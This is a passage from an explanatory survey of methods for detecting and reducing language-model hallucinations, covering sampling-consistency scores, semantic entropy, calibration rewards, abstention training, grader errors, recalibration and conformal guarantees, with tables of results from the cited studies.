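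To test these, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% were accurate. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score the same as the share of sentences that are false. The last column covers a harder task, finding sentences with major errors after excluding passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely.

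| Score | Any false sentence | Major errors, harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Best token-probability score | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Similarity to closest sentence | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Rarest word | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Contradiction | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Asking whether each version supports it | 0.93 | 0.53 |

The two best variants clearly beat token probabilities in the first column. The second column shows how much harder it is to find errors in a passage that is partly true, which is closer to what a current model would write. The best variant's figure on this harder task rose from 0.53 to 0.65 when the program used outside evidence, comparing each sentence with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with the 20 versions.

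A sentence can mix true and false claims, so later methods divide the text further. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) reduces the text to triples, such as "Canberra, capital of, Australia", and checks each one. Farquhar and colleagues extended semantic entropy to individual claims in biographies of 21 little-known people written by GPT-4. A language model listed the factual claims in each biography and, for each claim, wrote six questions it might answer. They used questions because a model asked to rewrite a sentence might describe the person's family in one version and their profession in the next. GPT-4 then answered each question three times without seeing the claim. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, averaged over the six questions.

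The 21 short biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were wrong. This method had a higher AUROC than an adapted P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate only after the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims. Most of the method's failures came from questions that did not address the point of the claim. The method also takes a lot of computation, since generating 18 new answers for each of the 150 claims makes 2,700 answers.

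### Predicting semantic entropy from one pass

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to get most of the benefit of semantic entropy without sampling extra answers for each new question. They recorded a model's activations on each training question, then sampled ten answers and computed their semantic entropy. They divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the group from the activations. Once trained, the probe needs no further samples. It can use the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

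Unlike the probes in the previous section, this one needs no right answers for training, so a developer can retrain it on any collection of questions. Kossen and colleagues found that it also worked better on new kinds of question than probes trained on correctness. They suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from a model's activations than truth is, because uncertainty is a property of the model and truth depends on the outside world. But the probe did not perform as well as full sampling. For long answers, *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, by Han, Band and colleagues, reports that probes reading a single answer performed comparably to methods that need many answers.

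### When the model repeats the same mistake

A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it all ten times it is asked. Its semantic entropy is then 0, the same as if it had been right ten times. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover such errors. A semantic entropy probe can't be expected to catch them either, because its training labels mark those questions as low in uncertainty.

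*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem by testing several scores on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. The paper defines an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as that answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs when the wrong answers were either all self-consistent or all not self-consistent.

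| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy can do worse than guessing here because sampled answers sometimes vary even when the model is right. Suppose that every wrong answer has an entropy of 0, as do 80% of the right ones. Pairing a right answer with a wrong one then gives a tie 80% of the time, and ties count half, so they add 0.40 to the AUROC. The other right answers have higher entropy than every wrong one, so they add nothing. The AUROC is 0.40, below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

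Tan and colleagues counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers to the same question, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's errors, and semantic entropy should catch a smaller share of its errors overall. Farquhar and colleagues had concluded that confabulations were a main category of error, which may be less true of today's strongest models than of those they tested. Neither study settles this, since both used models that are now old.

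Phillips and colleagues found the same weakness in Qwen3-4B, where many right and wrong answers on TriviaQA had a semantic entropy of about 0. A probe trained on correctness gave those answers different scores, and its AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy. On Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy did better, with an AUROC of 0.884 compared with 0.813 for the probe. Combining the two usually worked better than semantic entropy alone, but it didn't reliably help meet a target error rate on the hardest medical questions.

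Another option is to ask a different model, which may not have learned the same falsehood. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Comparing the two models' answers should therefore expose most of Qwen's repeated errors. But this result comes from one pair of models, and the comparison would also flag Qwen's right answers whenever Llama was wrong.

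Tan and colleagues fed the first model's answer into a second model instead of comparing answers directly. They trained a probe on the second model's activations and took a weighted average of both models' probes. This takes one extra pass, whereas they estimate that sampling from both models takes 10 to 20 extra answers per question. The last row of the table shows the improvement, some of which may come simply from using a more knowledgeable model. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on repeated errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best weighting gave the original probe no weight.

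### How many answers are enough

Kossen and colleagues report that 5 to 10 samples are typical, which multiplies the computation needed to generate answers by about the same amount. The entailment tests add less computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but comparing each new answer only with the first member of each group takes as few as nine comparisons if all the answers agree. The model that judges entailment can also be much smaller than the one that wrote the answers.

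The gains from further samples shrink quickly. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples on CoQA and saw no significant improvement beyond 10. SelfCheckGPT's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.76 with four versions of a passage and at 0.78 with 20. The variant that counts words needed the most versions, presumably because it has to estimate how rare each word is.

If a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, five samples will all contain it only 8% of the time, so even a small sample usually reveals some doubt. If it gives the wrong answer 90% of the time, all five samples will contain it in 59% of cases, all ten in 35% and all twenty in 12%. Extra samples therefore mainly help to catch errors that the model repeats nearly every time. They can't catch errors that it repeats every time, so for those the money is probably better spent on a second model or an outside source.

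Ten samples of a short answer may cost a fraction of a cent. Sampling long answers costs far more, and sampling an agent costs even more because each extra sample is a complete run with all its tool calls.

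## Training a model to state its confidence or decline to answer

Sampling ten answers doesn't change the model, so the extra computation must be repeated for every question. A developer can instead train the model to state its confidence reliably, or to decline to answer when it would probably be wrong. Ordinary training doesn't teach either behavior because it rewards guessing.

### Why guessing pays

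On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and declining earns 0. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but possibly less than it gives an answer rated fair that contains false statements. On tests that give no credit for declining, a model that answers "I don't know" when unsure will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

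A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k). To put the break-even point at a chosen threshold t, the penalty must be

k = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75/0.25 = 3. With +1 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, answering earns −0.6 on average at a 60% chance of being right, 0 at 75% and +0.6 at 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

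Of the ten answers scored in the first section, six were right and four were wrong. A model that gives all ten earns 6 points under ordinary grading but −6 with the penalty. If it gives only the five with at least 75% confidence, it earns 4 points under ordinary grading and 1 with the penalty.

Several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the SAT work this way. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state the confidence threshold in the instructions. A single model can then do well at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. They concede that the ideal penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which varies by use. They base their proposal on theory and a survey of benchmarks, not on an experiment showing that training under the new grading reduces guessing.

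### Why flawless training data still leads to errors

Some false statements originate earlier, in pretraining, when a network learns to predict a large collection of text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) considered arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Even a huge training set contains only some of the facts of this kind that people write down. A model that produces each kind of statement about as often as it occurs in real text must therefore sometimes produce statements about lunches that were not in its training data. Nearly all of these will be false, because far more of the possible statements are false than true and nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

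To estimate how often this happens, they used a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20 of the first 100 birds someone records belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data estimates how much the data has missed. With at least 99% probability over the choice of n training documents,

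hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are small when the training set is large and falsehoods far outnumber facts. If half of all posts about lunches appear only once, about half of what a calibrated model writes about lunches will be false.

The proof assumes that the documents are independent, that each contains at most one such fact and no errors, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. Most of these conditions are more favorable than those real models face, so the authors expect real models to do worse. The theorem does not explain why models invent references, since the title of a published article usually appears many times in the training data. It also does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules.

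Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". They compared writing a valid answer with an easier task, telling valid answers from errors in an even mix of the two. Any language model can do the easier task if a program labels an answer valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a cutoff. They proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

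A model that cannot recognise valid answers will therefore also write invalid ones, whether it lacks the facts or is too weak for the task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably.

For arbitrary facts, the new lower bound on the error rate is again the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, minus some corrections. Suppose a model learns birthdays from 100 million training examples, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The corrections for the number of possible dates and the size of the training set come to about 2 percentage points, so a calibrated model would give a wrong date at least 18% of the time.

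Neither paper concludes that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make an error. The theorem does not apply to this program because the program is not calibrated in the sense used here, which concerns how often a model writes each statement. Calibration of stated confidence is a different property, so the theorem does not rule out a model that declines doubtful questions and states accurate probabilities about the rest.

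The 2025 analysis acknowledges that it treats every reply as right, wrong or declined, with no degrees of error, and that it leaves out ambiguous questions. It also argues that access to a search engine doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### What later training does to calibration

After pretraining, developers usually tune a model on human preferences. Both papers reprint OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala point out that this tuning also aimed to reduce hallucinations, so making fewer false statements may involve some loss of calibration. Stated confidence may suffer less than token probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023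 finding that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models tuned on human preferences.

Many developers then add reasoning training, in which the model writes out its working before it answers. The model earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, which gives it the same incentive to guess. Damani and colleagues measured how this training affects stated confidence, as did *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The table gives ECE before and after this training. Questions in the HotpotQA set require facts from two different paragraphs.

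| Study | Model and training questions | Questions like the training data | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.29 |
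| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 |

ECE rose slightly on unfamiliar questions but mostly fell on familiar ones, largely because accuracy improved. These models state high confidence on almost every question, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows when they get more answers right. In the first row, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

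Measures conflict in a similar way when confidence is taken from token probabilities. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B reasoning training and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. ECE improved from 0.311 to 0.248, but AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, and a measure that counts only overconfident groups of answers worsened from 0.312 to 0.362. Such conflicts may partly explain why published studies disagree about whether reasoning helps or harms calibration.

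### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With "correct" equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

The squared term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, its expected value is

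p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6, 0.33 for stating 0.9 and 0.40 for stating 1. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability always gives the lowest average penalty.

When q = p, the expected total reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This increases with p, so the model also gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

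Without the point for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to 0%. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, can fail even with that point included, because it penalises uncertainty so heavily that an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right scores lower than a deliberately wrong one. In a toy task of predicting the next of five outcomes, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while the Brier version was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA the logarithmic version did not collapse, but its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

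The main experiment used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with one or both of the necessary paragraphs removed from two thirds of them so that the model would see questions it could not answer from the text. Another model was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares ordinary reasoning training with RLCR, in that order.

| Model and training questions | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
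|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% → 61.3% | 0.38 → 0.09 | 50.8% → 49.3% | 0.48 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% → 61.8% | 0.36 → 0.23 | 65.5% → 65.6% | 0.29 → 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 | 43.9% → 44.0% | 0.52 → 0.31 |

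RLCR reduced ECE in every test and changed accuracy little, but confidence on unfamiliar questions was still far from reliable. ECE also varied widely across the datasets behind the averages. After RLCR, the first model in the table had an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on the harder SimpleQA, where it got 12.1% of questions right. Ordinary reasoning training left the model much worse calibrated on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.88 at almost the same accuracy.

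Because calibration on familiar questions is easy to repair, AUROC is a better guide to what the training adds. On HotpotQA, RLCR's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 from averaging the token probabilities of the ordinary model's answers. On mathematics, RLCR reached 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a separate classifier trained to predict correctness. The best reason to use RLCR seems to be its performance on unfamiliar questions, where it reached 0.68 after training on HotpotQA and no alternative exceeded 0.60.

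Most of RLCR's benefit comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of RLCR's replies raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the replies' length by more than half.

### When the stated number barely moves

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model outputs. Wang and colleagues found that, before training, three models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers. A model that almost never outputs 0.3 has few chances to learn when 0.3 would be right. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Qwen3-14B's mean confidence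 stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 through 437 training steps, although the researchers had done little to tune the method.

Wang and colleagues added a stage before reinforcement learning to spread out the model's stated confidence levels. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence, which was the average of the question's success rate and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 were right, the right answers got a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They then trained the model on equal numbers of answers for each target, but had it imitate the reasoning of only the right ones. Starting RLCR from this model lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on familiar questions and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy rose by nearly two percentage points on both. The extra stage also improved ECE and AUROC for the four other training methods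 they tried.

Researchers disagree about whether RLCR lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, because training that makes right answers more probable also raises confidence. Their method, DCPO, applies one reward to the reasoning and answer and a separate one to the confidence. On the five mathematics sets it reached 60.8% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, with a similar ECE. But the ordinary reasoning model's accuracy also fell, from 60.4% to 57.4%, when it had to state a confidence, so RLCR itself probably accounts for only about one point of the four-point gap between it and the ordinary model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, RLCR was slightly more accurate than DCPO on mathematics. The loss may be larger for programming, where Ma and colleagues saw accuracy on one benchmark fall from 32.0% to 26.7%.

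Other papers train different confidence estimates. *CALIBER* (2026) trains the model to give one estimate before reasoning and another after it, and *RL-ARC* (2026) trains the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) avoids sampling the confidence number as text, so that training can adjust it directly. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), similar rewards helped an agent predict early in a run whether it would succeed, raising AUROC by 0.048 to 0.101.

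### Training a model to decline

Language models struggle to decline to answer when they should, and reasoning training often makes this worse, according to AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark on unanswerable questions cited by Damani and colleagues.

Several research groups have tried to correct this by rewarding "I don't know" during training. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and declining scores something in between, such as 0.5. With a score of 0.5 for declining, answering has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Scoring right answers 1, wrong answers -1 and declining 0 creates the same incentive, so this method applies Kalai and colleagues' proposal to training.

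Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its accuracy matched RLCR's at 62.1%, but its ECE was 0.31 and its AUROC 0.61. They suggest that the reward only teaches the model whether its confidence is above 50%, and that a model that learns to decline hard questions may stop trying to solve them. However, the comparison favours RLCR because it tests stated confidence, which the reward for declining never trained, rather than how well the model chose when to decline.

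A reward of 0.5 also builds one threshold into the model, and a medical service will need a higher threshold than a quiz app. A model that states its confidence can serve both, since each can set its own threshold. Putting the threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would allow the same flexibility if the model learned to follow it.

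## Testing a score on labelled answers and setting the threshold

To set a threshold, a developer needs to know how often the model is wrong on answers that score above it. The developer can't rely on published results for this, because the same score may work well for one model or kind of question and badly for another. The developer has to test the score on the questions the system will receive.

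### Collecting and labelling answers

The test starts with a random sample of real questions, or the closest available substitute. The model should answer them with the same prompt and settings as in the finished system, and a person labels each answer right or wrong. It is best to split the sample in advance into three parts: one for choosing and rescaling the score, one for setting the threshold and one for a final check. A threshold usually looks better on the answers used to choose it than on new ones.

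For *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) did their own labelling of GPT-4's answers to 50 inputs from each of three datasets, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They divided each answer into claims, checked the claims on Google and labelled each one factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, counting factual and subjective claims as acceptable. They finished labelling before running their experiments, so the results could not influence the labels. A developer needs similar rules for borderline cases, because accepting unverifiable claims, for instance, would lower the measured error rate even though the answers were the same.

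### When the grader makes mistakes

Labelling by hand is slow, so most studies use an automatic grader that compares each answer with a reference answer. One common grader, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The answer contains the whole reference (a recall of 1), but only one of its six words matches (a precision of 1/6). F1, the usual way of combining the two, is 0.29. Kuhn and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 to test semantic entropy, so their grader would mark this right answer wrong.

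Such mistakes can make a score look better or worse than it is. The ten answers in the first section had an AUROC of 0.875. If a grader wrongly marks answer 7 as an error, the AUROC rises to 0.92, because that answer had a fairly low confidence of 0.65 and now looks like a mistake that the score caught. If the grader instead wrongly marks answer 1, which had the highest confidence, the AUROC falls to 0.68.

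*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that random grading errors only add noise when comparing uncertainty scores, but errors correlated with a score bias the comparison. Answer length often creates this correlation, because sequence probability falls as answers get longer and ROUGE-L F1 tends to mark long answers wrong. Sequence probability then appears to detect errors when both measures only reflect length.

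They tested eight scores with seven graders, on four models and four datasets, and the ranking of the scores changed with the grader. Answer length, which they also tried as a score, was competitive with real uncertainty methods when the grader measured word overlap or compared embeddings, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. The language-model judges agreed best with human labels on 450 answers, each labelled by four people. Most of the graders used in earlier studies agreed poorly with those labels. Some published rankings may therefore partly reflect the choice of grader.

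Answer length is worth including in every test because it takes almost no compute. If a score performs barely better than length, there is little reason to generate ten samples or train a probe.

A model used to grade answers needs checking too. If it also helps to produce the score, its mistakes may affect both the score and the grades in the same way. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, compared several graders with their own reading of 100 answers from each of two datasets. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, word overlap made no mistakes with a suitable cut-off. On Temporal Sequences, which has many long answers, F1 made 45 mistakes and recall made 13. A language model that rated each answer's similarity to the reference from 1 to 10 made four with the best cut-off.

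They also explain how to allow for the remaining mistakes:

true errors ≤ errors the grader reports + wrong answers the grader accepts

If the grader marks 8% of answers wrong, and a hand check suggests that it mistakenly accepts up to another 5% of all answers, the true error rate could be as high as 13%.

### Testing ambiguous questions separately

Most studies use questions with a single right answer, so a score that does well in them may do worse on questions with several. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. A model that gives each of them a third of the time has high semantic entropy, even though every answer is correct.

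Suppose a model gives answer X half the time and answer Y the other half. The model has nothing to learn if both answers are valid and equally common, but it still has something to learn if only X is right. The samples look the same in both cases, and Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed from the model's answer probabilities alone can distinguish them.

To measure the effect, they estimated how often each valid answer to a question should occur by counting its mentions in Wikipedia. They defined a model's ignorance as the gap between this distribution and the model's own (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero when the two match. The table gives the chance that, of two questions, the one with the larger gap gets the higher uncertainty score. As with AUROC, 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion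 parameters.

| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA (several) | AmbigQA (several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Probe (small neural network) | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many scores pointed the wrong way, with higher uncertainty where the model's distribution was closer to the true one.

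These results probably overstate the problem for someone who only wants to catch wrong answers. A model that always replies "oxygen" is never wrong, but this measure counts it as lacking knowledge because it never mentions heat or fuel. A more direct test is to collect ambiguous questions from the intended use, mark every valid answer as correct, and calculate the AUROC and error rate on those questions alone. If the score performs poorly on them, they need a different score or a check against a source.

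### Recalibrating

Once a score ranks answers well, labelled examples can turn it into a usable probability. Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × old score + b))

A program chooses the numbers a and b that make the observed labels most probable. Isotonic regression assumes only that the new score never falls as the old one rises. It sorts the answers by their old score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the higher-scored group is less accurate than the one below it. Each answer's new score is the accuracy of its group.

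For the ten answers in the first section, isotonic regression gives a confidence of 0 to the three lowest-scored answers, .75 to the four between .65 and .85, and 1 to the three at .90 and above. Three right answers are too small a sample to justify a confidence of 1. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it usually works better with few labels, while isotonic regression can fit more varied patterns when there are many.

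Rescaling often greatly improves calibration, as it did for Alves and Vermeersch's probe. Abbasli and colleagues found that it also improved the confidence estimates of Mistral 7B, an open model. But neither method can improve the ranking, because neither moves a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one. Any threshold on the new scores therefore accepts the same answers as some threshold on the old ones. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may make the AUROC look better on the answers used for fitting. In the example, the AUROC rises from 0.875 to 0.94 because the confident mistake now ties with three right answers that it used to outrank.

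Improving the ranking requires new information, such as a second score or the topic of the question. Rescaling the scores separately for each topic can help if the model is overconfident about one topic and underconfident about another.

### Setting the threshold by cost

With calibrated confidence, the best threshold follows from what mistakes and reviews cost. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, a review by a person costs 1, and a reviewed answer is always right in the end. If an answer has a probability p of being right, using it unchecked costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. That is less than the cost of a review when p is above 0.9. In general, the system should answer when

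p > 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

This is a form of Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. The penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests follow the same logic.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If 5% of reviewed answers are still wrong, the expected cost of a review rises to 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the threshold drops to 85%.

If the scores are not calibrated, a developer can calculate the total cost at each threshold on labelled answers instead. For the ten answers in the first section, with the original costs:

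| Answer only at or above | Answers used | Errors among them | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no threshold | 10 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| .65 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| .80 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| .90 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| review everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A threshold of .90 gives the lowest total, which is also lower than the total for reviewing every answer. It is worth comparing a score with reviewing everything before building a system around it. If an error counted as only 2, the .65 threshold would give the lowest total, at 5.

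### How many answers the test needs

None of the answers accepted at the .90 threshold were wrong, but there were only three of them. A system that was wrong half the time would get three in a row right one time in eight.

Suppose the developer wants to claim that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted answers would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59 (4.8%). So 59 accepted answers without an error support the claim with 95% confidence. If one answer is wrong, the developer needs 93 answers. Claiming an error rate below 1% requires 299 answers without an error. Three answers without an error support only a claim that the error rate is below 63%.

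The calculation covers only accepted answers. If the system accepts half of its answers, it has to process about 118 questions to produce 59 accepted answers, and only those 59 need labels.

The developer must also fix the threshold before looking at these labels. Someone who tries ten thresholds and picks one with no errors has ten chances to pass by luck. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false claim by ten, which raises the requirement from 59 answers to 104.

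### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guarantee. The guarantee holds however good or bad the model and its score are, provided the labelled cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent random samples from the same stream of questions meet this condition.

In its standard form, the method returns a set of possible answers. For multiple-choice questions, a developer can run the model on 99 labelled questions, record the probability it gave the right option in each, and sort these probabilities from highest to lowest. The 90th is the threshold. If it is 0.2, the right option had a probability of at least 0.2 in 90 of the 99 questions. For a new question, the method keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives options A to D probabilities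 of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains A and B.

When the new question is sorted among the 99 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of landing in one of the first 90. The set therefore contains the right option at least 90% of the time. With n labelled cases and a permitted failure rate α, the method takes the number in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. A 5% failure rate requires at least 19 cases.

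A poor score makes the sets larger but doesn't break the guarantee. A system might answer when the set holds one option and pass the question to a person otherwise. But the 90% guarantee applies to all the sets together, so the answers the system gives could be wrong more than 10% of the time.

Listing every possible answer is impractical for open-ended text, so researchers have adapted the idea for declining to answer and for removing doubtful claims.

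### Declining with a guarantee

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested a method called conformal abstention on Google's Gemini Pro. The model gives one answer at temperature 0 and ten more at 0.9. It then compares them, and the score is the number of extra answers that match the original. The method tries each threshold on n labelled questions and chooses the lowest one for which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

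With 199 labelled questions and α at 5%, the system may answer up to nine of them wrongly. This limit guarantees that, on average, the system will answer at most a fraction α of new questions wrongly.

That share is measured over all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only 80 of the 199 questions and gets nine wrong, the error rate among its answers is 11%. A system that answers one question in five could meet a 5% target while a quarter of its answers were wrong. Users see only the answers, so they could easily mistake the guarantee for a limit on the error rate among those answers.

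The method controls the share of all questions that are answered wrongly, because raising the threshold can never increase that share. The error rate among answered questions, however, can rise with the threshold. In the ten-answer example, it rose from 14% to 20% when the threshold went from .65 to .80, because the higher threshold removed two right answers and kept the mistake.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled questions, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also tested methods that limit this risk. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled questions and α is again 5%. The simple rule accepts a threshold that gives up to 4.9% wrong answers in the sample. If we want to be 95% sure of meeting the target, a general-purpose bound (Hoeffding's inequality) allows only 1.1%, while an exact calculation for right-or-wrong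 outcomes allows 3.8%. The choice of bound can therefore greatly affect how many questions the system answers.

In experiments, the method kept wrong answers within the target. On Temporal Sequences, counting matching answers led to far fewer refusals than using the answer's log-probability. On TriviaQA, the two led to about the same number of refusals.

### Removing doubtful claims

For long answers, Mohri and Hashimoto developed conformal factuality, which deletes claims instead of rejecting the whole text. They had GPT-4 split an answer into claims and write five alternative answers. Each claim's score was the number of alternatives that contained it. For every labelled answer, they found the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims were true. They sorted these thresholds and took the one in the position given by the conformal rule. For a new answer, the program removes every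 claim that scores below that threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a text.

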